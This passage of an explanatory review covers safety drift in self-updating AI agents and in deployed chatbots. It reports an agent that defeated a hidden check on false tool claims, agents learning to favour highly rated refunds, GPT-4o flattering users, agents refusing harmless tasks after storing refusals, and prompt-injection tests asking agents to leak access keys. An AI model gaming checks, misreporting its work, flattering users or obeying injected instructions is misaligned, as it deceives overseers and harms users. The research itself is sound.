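| Ethics | Failure to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better | Both |
| Toxicity | The most offensive of five continuations of a sentence | No clear change | The stages roughly cancelled out |
| Stereotyping | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% worse | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | Correct answers to 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% worse | Imitation |
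| Privacy | Disclosure of details the prompt had marked as private | 12% worse | Comparison |

The ethics figure is a relative change. The share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell by 17.5 percentage points, from 56.8% to about 39%. The stereotyping figure must also be relative, since the models went from agreeing with fewer than 40% of the statements to more than 80%.

These two results may have the same cause. In the stereotyping test, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, and the right answer was always no. In the ethics test, it had to say whether an action was morally wrong, and the right answer was always yes. A model that had become more likely to say yes would therefore have improved on ethics and got worse on stereotyping, even if its moral judgement and prejudices had not changed. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models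 more inclined to agree with users, but only to explain the stereotyping result. A test that included harmless actions and accurate statements would show whether this also explains the ethics result.

The privacy test is also narrow. In the published example, the user supplies four people's phone numbers and then asks for one of them, although the model's instructions forbid revealing it. A model that answers has disobeyed an instruction, but the user has learned nothing new. The result is still a concern for assistants that handle other people's data, because such a model might also disobey when the user doesn't already know the number. The test provides little evidence about membership inference, which concerns the training data.

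The explanation for toxicity is more convincing because Li and colleagues checked it against the data. A standard toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Imitating the preferred responses could therefore make a model slightly more toxic, while learning to avoid the rejected ones could make it less toxic.

The harm to truthfulness and privacy may be avoidable. Li and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples contributed to each change and suggested that developers could remove the most harmful ones. They did not report retraining a model without those examples, so it is unknown how much this would help or whether it would make the models less useful.

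The results are also a poor guide to the size of the effect in current commercial models. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. That finding suggests that size alone will not solve the problem, but it is not evidence that preference training does the same damage at every size. Some developers also add rules or examples specifically about safety, which this experiment deliberately left out.

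The experiment shows that people's general preferences can be a poor proxy for properties they would care about if asked. This matters for systems such as Composer that learn from users' responses, because users may reward an answer without noticing that it is false or reveals something about another person. Penalising undesirable reasoning during training has a related risk, because it can make the reasoning trace less informative.

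### Ten pairs of properties

Cresswell collects conflicts of this kind for every pair among five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification. Uncertainty quantification means that the model gives a measure of its uncertainty. One way is to return a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A larger set means the model is less certain. The table gives one example from the review for each of the ten pairs.

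| Developers try to improve | What may suffer | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | Checking for bias usually requires sensitive data, such as people's race |
| Robustness | Fairness | Adversarial training can widen accuracy gaps between classes |
| Explainability | Fairness | Explanations may be less faithful to the model for some groups |
| Uncertainty quantification | Fairness | People make better decisions for groups with smaller answer sets |
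| Privacy | Robustness | Private training can leave the model easier to fool with small changes |
| Privacy | Explainability | Noise in training can make explanations less faithful |
| Uncertainty quantification | Privacy | Answer sets give a membership inference attack more information |
| Robustness | Explainability | Outside image recognition, adversarial training can make behaviour harder to explain |
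| Robustness | Uncertainty quantification | Adversarial training can make answer sets larger even for unaltered inputs |
| Uncertainty quantification | Explainability | A set of conflicting answers is harder to explain than one answer |

Many of these pairs also conflict in the other direction. For example, explanations can leak private data. Correcting for bias requires collecting sensitive data, and it can also harm privacy by making a model pay more attention to rare groups and so memorise their records more strongly.

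The conflict between fairness and uncertainty arises partly because people can mean different things by fairness. Suppose a medical model lists possible diagnoses for each patient. In one group, the lists average two diagnoses and include the right one for 95% of patients. In another, they average three and include the right one for 80%. A developer who considers this unfair could lengthen the second group's lists until they include the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, which might take an average of five diagnoses. But Cresswell cites evidence that people decide more accurately with shorter lists, so the change could lead doctors to make worse decisions for the group the developer meant to help.

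The review can't show how common conflicts are, because Cresswell set out to collect negative interactions. He acknowledges that positive ones exist but leaves most out, reasoning that someone managing risks needs to know what can go wrong. The first version of the review mentioned conflicting evidence that private training can make a model more robust, but the revised version omits it. That evidence would matter to a developer deciding whether to use private training.

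Other reviews report more mixed results. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) found that interactions between such properties may be positive, negative or dependent on context. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a study in which robustness and fairness benefited each other. According to research cited by Cresswell, the same bias correction can protect people against ordinary membership inference attacks but expose them to attacks designed to exploit differences between groups.

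Song and colleagues measured a loss of privacy, but the last row of the table describes a harder task rather than a loss, because a model that starts returning sets of answers may still explain its best answer as well as before. Most of the measured examples compare one method with ordinary training, so they show side effects but not trade-offs.

### The fictional bank and Cresswell's advice

Cresswell illustrates the danger with SiloBank, a fictional bank that uses AI to decide who gets a credit card. Its developers build a more accurate model and show it to specialist teams. One team approves its robustness and explanations, and another finds it unbiased, but the privacy team asks for better protection. The developers retrain the model with DP-SGD, which satisfies the privacy team, and the bank starts using the new version. Months later, a married couple with shared finances complain that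 the bank approved only one of them, and an audit finds that the model heavily disadvantages women.

Each team may have done its check competently. The mistake was to assume that the finding of no bias still held after retraining, when it applied to a model the bank no longer planned to use. This mistake is easier to make with a self-adjusting system, which may change its weights or memory again before the last team finishes its tests. The story is invented, and private training does not harm women in particular. It would do so here only if, for instance, the bank's records contained fewer women or their cases were harder for the model to predict.

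Cresswell advises developers to list and rank the relevant properties before they build a model, consulting its users and the people it will affect. They should choose a measure for each property where possible, consider in advance how the properties might interact, and estimate how likely and how serious each conflict would be. When they try to improve one property, they should measure the effect on all the others, not only on accuracy. They should settle any conflict by the ranking they agreed at the start.

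He considers the objection that all this could make models less accurate, and that an inaccurate model is useless however fair or robust it is. He replies that a company may be unable to use even a very accurate model if it breaks laws on discrimination or privacy. This is a good reason to meet legal requirements, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a company should give up for protection that the law doesn't require.

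Another objection is that some conflicts are fundamental, so nobody can improve every property at once. Cresswell accepts that this may be true and asks only that developers choose their priorities deliberately. The ranking helps but can't settle every case. For example, a bank that ranks privacy above fairness still has to decide whether a tiny gain in privacy justifies a large loss of fairness.

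The most practical objection is that nobody can manage so many interactions. Twelve properties, for example, form 66 pairs. Cresswell replies that developers can concentrate on the most serious risks and watch for unexpected ones. A developer can also learn what an update did to all twelve properties by testing each one before and after the update, without examining any pair separately. These tests would have been enough to save SiloBank. Studying pairs is mainly useful for predicting a conflict or finding out why it happened.

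### Correlations between models

Another way to look for conflicts is to score many existing models and see whether those that do well on one property do badly on another. *aiXamine* (2026) describes a service that evaluates language models in this way for safety, security and privacy. The evaluation is "black-box", meaning it uses only the models' responses, not their weights. The tests come from public benchmarks, and the service reaches commercial models through their makers' official interfaces, with the built-in safety filters on.

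Researchers usually summarise such scores with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. It is close to −1 if models with higher safety scores consistently have lower usefulness scores, and close to 0 if the two scores have no straight-line relationship. A weak correlation between models is compatible with a strong trade-off within each of them, as in this invented example:

| Model | Safety | Usefulness |
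|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 |

The correlation is zero, because models with a safety score of 80 are on average as useful as those with a score of 60. But suppose that within each model, with its present design and data, each extra point of safety lowers usefulness by one point. An update that makes model D 10 points safer raises its safety score from 80 to 90 and lowers its usefulness score from 80 to 70. If all four developers make the same change, every model becomes less useful, but the correlation is still zero.

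The correlation does not show the trade-off because the models also differ in overall quality. Model D may have better training data than model A, which would make it both safer and more useful. Comparing the two would then show the effect of better data, but D's developer wants to know how a particular update will change D.

A strong negative correlation would not prove a trade-off either. Models B and C alone have a correlation of −1, since the safer one is less useful. But model D matches the better of their two scores on each property, so their developers might be able to improve one property without worsening the other by adopting D's methods.

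The choice of models can also create a correlation. *aiXamine* lets companies submit models privately and make an examination private afterwards. Suppose the maker of model A hides the model's low scores. The correlation among the other three models is −0.5, so anyone who relied on the public results would see a conflict that is absent from the full set.

Small samples add uncertainty. If two properties had a correlation of −0.4 across 20 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to just above zero. Models are also often related. Five versions from one company may share most of their training data and safety methods, so they provide less evidence than five independent models would.

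Privacy scores need particular care because privacy covers several different things. An earlier paper on the service, *aiXamine* (2025), describes a single privacy score that combines tests of whether models disclose personal information, how they respond to privacy-sensitive requests and whether they reveal memorised training data. If a small model scored 80 for not revealing training data and 40 for handling requests, while a larger one scored 50 and 70, both would average 60. The combined score would show no effect of size on privacy, even though size had large effects in opposite directions on the two tests.

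A test run with filters switched on measures the whole service that customers use, which is the right measure for someone choosing between services. But if a filter blocks an unsafe response that the model would have given, the score will overstate the safety of the model itself. If a company changes the filter but not the model, the new score might also look like the result of retraining.

To find out whether two properties conflict within one system, a developer has to change it and measure both, as Song and colleagues did by varying the strength of adversarial training. The same applies to an agent with memory, where a change that improves safety may also make the agent refuse harmless requests.

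## Experiments on agents that update themselves

In most experiments, agents that learned from their own work became less safe, even when the work was harmless. Shao and colleagues tested changes to each of the four components in turn. For weights, memory and workflow, they compared the same agent before and after the change, which avoids the difficulty of comparing separate models.

### Weights

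Some models train themselves on problems they invent. In Absolute-Zero, for example, one model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way, with 7 billion or 14 billion weights, and a fifth with 70 billion that had trained on planning tasks it invented. All five gave fewer safe responses after training, although the data they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful.

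To see how the decline developed, the researchers ran the Absolute-Zero training themselves for 200 steps on two of the smaller models and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell gradually throughout the run, which makes this a case of drift.

Several of these models started from "base" versions, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. They were less cautious at the start than commercial assistants are, so the size of the decline may be different in commercial assistants.

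The change was easier to see in SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. The original version refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. After training itself, it carried out such instructions and clicked on phishing sites.

### Memory

One of the memory experiments used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it to write malicious programs, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

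With the strategies, the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor did what the request asked, so refusals fell about twice as much as harmful compliance rose.

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that learn a misleading shortcut from past ratings. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. In one medical case, a person had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the shortcut over the user's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases. Without the history, no model gave an unsafe response.

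Because the researchers wrote the histories, these cases show how a model responds to a misleading memory, but not how often an agent would acquire one. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service comes closer to showing how often this happens. The researchers tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and then associated refunds with high ratings.

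A memory can therefore cause harm suddenly, whereas the decline during self-training was gradual. But this was a single simulation with only ten test requests. Rerunning the later rounds without the memory of that refund would better test whether it caused the collapse.

### Tools

To study tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file into a folder, and the agent could write and save a program to do it. The second involved a hidden danger, such as a new archive containing a file whose name would make it overwrite part of the operating system.

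Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The saved program was flawed in 34.5% of all cases, and in another 31% the program was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

There are no earlier measurements to compare these figures with. An agent that wrote a new program for the second task might have made the same mistake, so the experiment does not show how much of the danger comes from saving tools. Saving a flawed program does, however, let one mistake recur in every later task that uses it.

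In one of five additional cases, a tool was adequate for its first job but harmful in the next. An agent wrote a program to remove a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used the same program on medical data, where it left patients' ages and postcodes in place. Those two facts can be enough to identify a patient, for example if a village has only one 97-year-old.

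Agents can also adopt tools that other people have written. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects to make 371 samples, then offered these to agents built on six models. The highest refusal rate among the models was 7.28%. This rate measures how well a model detects attacks, and the model may have been equally bad at detecting them before it learned anything.

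### Workflow

A program called AFlow improves an agent's workflow by trying variations and keeping those that score well. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 iterations on coding problems. The agent started with a single step that produced an answer. In the best workflow AFlow found, the agent wrote three answers independently, then combined them into one.

This harmless-looking change reduced the agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious code from 36.3% to 5.6% and raised its harmful-compliance rate from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step tended to select the most detailed answer. In one case, it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation of the communication.

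This preference could greatly reduce refusals. Suppose each answer has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step returns a refusal only if all three answers are refusals. The agent would then refuse 0.363³ = 4.8% of requests, close to the 5.6% in the experiment. However, the three answers probably agreed more often than independent answers would, because the experiment used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little. Other differences between the workflows may therefore have contributed.

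### Learning only from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, examined whether memories of harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe. They tested seven models in agents that browse the web or do chores in a simulated home. The agents completed ordinary tasks and stored lessons from them, then retrieved the three most relevant lessons for each new task. In the offline tests, the memory was complete before the agent started work, while in the online tests it kept growing as the agent worked.

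Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents harmful tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that five of the models carried out on BrowserART, a safety test for web-browsing agents.

| Model | No lessons | Offline lessons | Online lessons | Longer prompt, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 64% | 49% |
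| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 79% | 68% |

The last column shows a control for prompt length. Retrieved lessons lengthen the prompt, and long prompts can make models perform worse, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra description of the same length. Harmful compliance stayed close to its original level, so the content of the lessons must account for most of the increase. The main results of Shao and colleagues' coding experiment include no such control.

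The BrowserART percentages are all whole numbers, which fits a test of 100 tasks. With so few tasks, a rise of 13 for one model could partly be luck. But offline lessons raised harmful compliance for all seven models on all three safety tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points, and chance is unlikely to explain 21 increases out of 21.

In the online tests, harmful compliance rose sharply at first and then stayed high, even in a longer run of more than 800 steps. Agents that retrieved more lessons at a time also behaved less safely, although each lesson was harmless by itself.

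### A learned tendency to act

Zhao and colleagues think the lessons made agents more inclined to act. An agent that has completed only harmless tasks has stored many examples of how to finish a job and none of when to refuse one. For example, if it has learned how to log in to a forum, find a member and send a message, those lessons will help with every step when someone asks it to send a threat, but they won't help it recognize that it should refuse.

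To check this explanation, the researchers read the cases where adding lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 50% of these cases to general routines for completing tasks. Another 45% involved steps that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame in a home. In the remaining 5%, the lessons had mainly taught the agent to format its commands correctly.

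That last group does not show a loss of caution, because the agent had previously avoided doing harm only because it was clumsy. The group was larger in the household tests, at 26.5% of cases for GPT-4o and 38.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's harmful compliance in those tests rose from 30.1% to 36.8% with online lessons, but this rise overstates how much caution it lost.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers sorted the cases by judgement. They also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of three Qwen3 models. In the largest, Qwen3-32B, the lessons had a strong influence throughout the network, while the influence of the filler text faded. This supports the view that the model was using the lessons, but it cannot show that a general tendency to act caused the harm.

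### Storing refusals

Memories of completed tasks may encourage an agent to act, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether memories of refusals would restrain it. They mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' work and controlled what the agents stored. When GPT-4o stored only examples of completing the harmful tasks, it complied with harmful requests increasingly often. When it stored refusals, alone or alongside completions, most of the increase disappeared.

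However, the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that it was refusing some of them. For example, an agent that remembers refusing to publish someone's home address might decline to enter an address on a delivery form.

They call this a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. The two conflicted in the memory system they tested, but a better system might avoid much of the conflict, for instance by storing the reason for each refusal or by retrieving a refusal only when the new request is harmful in the same way. Until someone tests such alternatives, it is unclear whether the lost usefulness is avoidable.

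### Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Developers see a similar loss of safety when they fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), from Lexsi Labs, reviews this research. Fine-tuning an advanced model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers have found the same effect in several families of open models.

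One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of what the weights encode, and that training for another purpose overwrites it. Seth and colleagues note that this is disputed, because other researchers could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. Overwriting also cannot explain the results from agents with memory, whose weights did not change, so harmless experience seems to weaken safety in at least two ways.

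Training a model on harmful data from one narrow field can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, which is known as emergent misalignment. Shao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which training on insecure code had this effect. They regard this as different from misevolution because people chose the bad examples.

The dividing line is less clear in practice, because very few bad examples may be enough to make a model more dishonest. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) mixed wrong medical answers into good training examples. They measured dishonesty as how often a model under pressure contradicted what it otherwise appeared to believe. When 1% of the examples were wrong, Qwen3-235B's dishonesty rate was about 30 percentage points higher than before training, and a smaller model's rate was about 24 points higher.

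These figures compare the trained models with the originals, so they include any effect of the good examples. The fairer comparison is with a model trained only on good examples. However, dishonesty fell as the share of wrong answers fell from 50% to 1%, which suggests that the wrong answers caused at least some of the dishonesty.

Another of their experiments is closer to self-adjustment. The models trained on their own conversations, which were selected by how satisfied simulated users were. When some users were biased toward answers that suited them, the models became more dishonest than they did with normal users. The selection had picked out bad examples from the models' own conversations, although nobody had written any. A company that retrains an assistant on highly rated conversations runs the same risk, though real users are less consistent than simulated ones.

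### A coding agent that defeated a check

Self-adjustment can also raise a safety score without improving safety. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program, changing its tools and workflow but not the underlying language model. The agent is named after Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they help.

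The system keeps an archive of versions. At each iteration, it chooses one, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions. The chosen version reads the logs of its own tests, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. For instance, one version could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but its successor could replace a single passage. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 iterations, the share of programming problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on one test, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

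In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from making false claims about its tools, such as reporting the results of a program it had never run. They scored each version of the agent with functions that detected such claims. The agent found ways to make fewer of them, but it also improved its score by defeating the check, which the researchers call "objective hacking", even though they had hidden the checking functions from it.

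An agent may be able to defeat a hidden check if it controls the evidence the check relies on. Suppose a program detects false claims by comparing an agent's report with a log of the tools the agent ran. An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to change how it keeps the log without ever seeing that program.

The archive could make undetected cheating worse, because versions with higher scores are more likely to produce successors, which would inherit the trick. The archive also helps people investigate, since they can trace each version to its parent and read the code that changed. This single case from one system doesn't show how often such cheating happens.

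### Newer models and null results

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the misevolution study's memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Their results are useful but not an independent replication, because the team included several researchers from the original study. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across the 11 models in the memory test. In the last column, the prompt included a safety reminder.

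| Scenario | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The misleading histories still had a large effect. But in sales, the models gave unsafe responses about half the time even without those histories, whereas the original study found none. Memory therefore accounts for only part of the sales result.

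Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four scenarios, with or without memory, so the failure is not inevitable. But its resistance to this one kind of misleading memory evidently did not extend to other kinds of update. In Liu and colleagues' tool tests, it reused saved tools unsafely in 40% of cases and adopted 86% of the malicious software projects. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, harmless lessons made it less safe.

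The newer models reused saved tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases, compared with 56% to 76% for the models in the original study. Liu and colleagues say the rate was zero before the agents began to evolve. That comparison is of little use, because they counted a case only if the agent reused a saved tool, which an agent with no saved tools cannot do.

Another null result comes from agents that modified themselves on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent's basic instructions in a file the agent can rewrite. After 48 hours, Liu and colleagues gave the file one agent had rewritten to four models. They tested each model on 30 web pages containing hidden instructions, such as to send the agent's access key to an attacker. With the new file, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for one model, from 7 to 4 for another,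 and by one for each of the other two.

The agents had therefore become no easier to attack, and perhaps harder. This is the opposite of the decay that Wang, Li and colleagues predicted for closed groups of agents, though Moltbook is not closed. A likely reason is what the agents read on Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks. The result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the effect of experience depends on its content.

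However, the Moltbook test was small and measured resistance to hidden instructions rather than refusal of harmful requests. Three of the four models also received a file written by a different model, so the results reflect the effect of the rewritten file more than the effect of self-modification on each agent.

### Limits the experiments share

Most of the evidence comes from open models. Retraining a model requires access to its weights, so the self-training experiments leave out the leading commercial models. The memory and tool experiments include several of them, but the largest fall in refusals occurred in one open model. Commercial services may also have filters that block harmful requests regardless of what the agent has learned.

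Language models judged many of the results. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, even in their tests of GPT-4o itself, although they report that its judgements agreed closely with people's. A judge that is equally strict before and after an update cannot create a false difference between the two. But an update may change an agent's style, and a judge might mistake a more detailed answer for a more harmful one. For their 40 memory cases, Shao and colleagues used a human judge as well as a language model.

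The experiments were also short compared with months of use in a product. The coding agent's memory came from three rounds of work, the workflow from 20 iterations, and the longest run lasted just over 800 steps. Longer use could do more damage, but it could also give people time to notice and correct the problem. Researchers wrote many of the scenarios to expose particular failures, so the results show that these failures can happen, but the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

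### Was safety lost or left unselected?

An agent may refuse less often because it can no longer recognise harm, or because something else now takes priority over refusing. The second explanation would fit the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that selection for usefulness can drop safety conditions. Refusal would also be easier to restore in that case, because the agent could still recognise harm.

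In the memory experiments, the agents kept the ability to refuse. Their weights had not changed, and agents whose prompts contained no lessons behaved much as they had at the start. The workflow experiment also left the model's weights unchanged, and the model may still have written refusals that the final step discarded. Self-training, by contrast, may have damaged the ability, in which case deleting a memory file or a workflow step would not restore it.

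Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each component. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and make its own decision. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the final step to pay attention to safety.

| Experiment | Measure | Before the update | After it | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, coding agent | Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
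| Memory, coding agent | Harmful-compliance rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory, 40 cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful-compliance rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions recovered only 28% of the lost refusals for memory and 24% for the workflow. The repair for weights, a short period of safety training, raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

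Reminders worked much better against malicious software. When Shao and colleagues told agents to assess a project and refuse it if it was unsafe, the best model's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0%. Among the newer models, Gemini 3 Pro adopted 95% of malicious projects without a reminder and 3% with one, while Seed-OSS adopted 89% with or without one. These figures don't show how many safe projects the agents would have rejected.

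Reminders about memory were less reliable, and results sometimes got worse. In Liu and colleagues' sales scenario, the share of unsafe responses from two models rose from 80% to 100%. With about ten cases per scenario, that is a difference of only two cases, but it gives no sign that reminders reliably fix the problem.

Developers have more options for repairing weights. Seth and colleagues sort more than 30 methods into four groups:

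- Patching calculates how safety training changed a model's weights, and adds that difference to the damaged model.
- Constrained training limits the damage while the model is learning.
- Unlearning trains the model away from harmful content.
- Steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes.

Constrained training is the most natural fit for a model that trains itself, because designers can build the constraint into the update loop. Patching and unlearning repair one finished version, which the model may then change. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that a little more training after unlearning can bring back hazardous behaviour.

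Designers can also change what the loop selects for. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that include safety in the score used to choose new versions, or that check each update before keeping it. In the AFlow experiment, for instance, the program could have rejected any workflow that refused fewer harmful requests than the original, then chosen the one that performed best at coding from the rest. But the Darwin Gödel Machine case shows that designers would have to prevent the agent from tampering with the measurement.

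Most of these repairs have passed only tests run immediately afterward. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. For example, if the customer-service agent deleted its memory of the well-rated refund, it could learn the same lesson from the next customer who rated a refund highly.

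## What deployed systems and their records show

In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, because the new version flattered users. This is the best-documented case of a side effect of user feedback in a widely used product. Records of deployed systems are harder to interpret than laboratory experiments, because only the company that trained a system can repeat the training with one change left out. Outsiders can compare the system's answers over time, but they often don't know what the company changed or why.

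### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time and had offered the model, GPT-4o, for almost a year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, explains how the company prepares an update. Developers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. During training, several reward signals score the model's responses.

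OpenAI's April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If developers add one new signal with a weight of 20%, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by (0.8 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.06 points. If they add both, the main signal's weight falls to 60%, and the flattering answer scores higher by (0.4 × 0.5) − (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.08 points. Testing each new signal separately would not reveal the problem.

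OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user might give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan and regret the rating only after the plan fails, when nobody is collecting ratings. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which is more dangerous than flattery. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

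Before OpenAI released the update, its scores on standard sets of questions were generally good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, but its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users.

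The trial with users was also a weak check on the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings. A flattering model could therefore do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI had to weigh the users' approval against the testers' unease, and it now says that releasing the update was the wrong call.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to include sycophancy in its release tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to explain the known limitations of small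 updates.

OpenAI's developers chose the rewards, ran the training and approved the release, so the case is evidence about the side effects of feedback-driven training, not autonomous self-modification. But an agent that chose its own updates based on their ratings would face the same pressure, possibly without testers to notice that something felt wrong.

It is unclear whether the flattery was an avoidable side effect or part of a trade-off. Restoring the old version removed every change at once, and neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model without users' thumbs ratings. Those ratings probably played a role, but this has not been proven.

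Later models appear to have improved. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often models showed behaviour linked to users' delusions. The rate rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Sycophancy in GPT-5.4 returned to about 21%, roughly the GPT-4 Turbo level. A newer model can therefore be worse than an older one on a property that its developers later improve. Because these are separate models, the figures do not show what effect user ratings had.

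### Tay and later systems that keep learning

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in March 2016, is an older example of live interaction affecting a product. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would become smarter as more people talked to it, and would record its conversations to adapt its speech to each user. Within a day, users had led it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

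Some of Tay's worst messages were copies of phrases that users had asked it to repeat. Copying on request is not self-adjustment, since nothing has to persist after the reply. Microsoft has not published enough about how Tay learned for outsiders to tell how many of the other messages came from lasting changes. Tay is better evidence that hostile users can quickly exploit a public chatbot than that ordinary use makes one drift. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, did not depend on anyone intending harm.

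Cursor's Composer is a clearer current example of a product that keeps learning, and its developers have described side effects they noticed and corrected. But companies can report only the side effects they detect, and they have little reason to publicise those they fail to fix. Such accounts therefore cannot show how often continuous learning does harm.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

Outside researchers can study a deployed system by asking it the same questions at different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of two models behind ChatGPT in this way. The table shows some of its results for GPT-4.

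| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counted "happy numbers" correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as supplied | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that ran once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Gave an opinion in reply to survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answered them when a trick prompt tried to defeat its safeguards | 78% | 31% |
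| Answered questions that required several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows about code come from the same answers to 50 programming problems. The June version usually put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the testing program could not run the code with the marks in place. With the marks removed, the June version's code was better than the earlier version's. The update would have helped a person copying code from a chat window, but it might have broken a product that ran the answers automatically.

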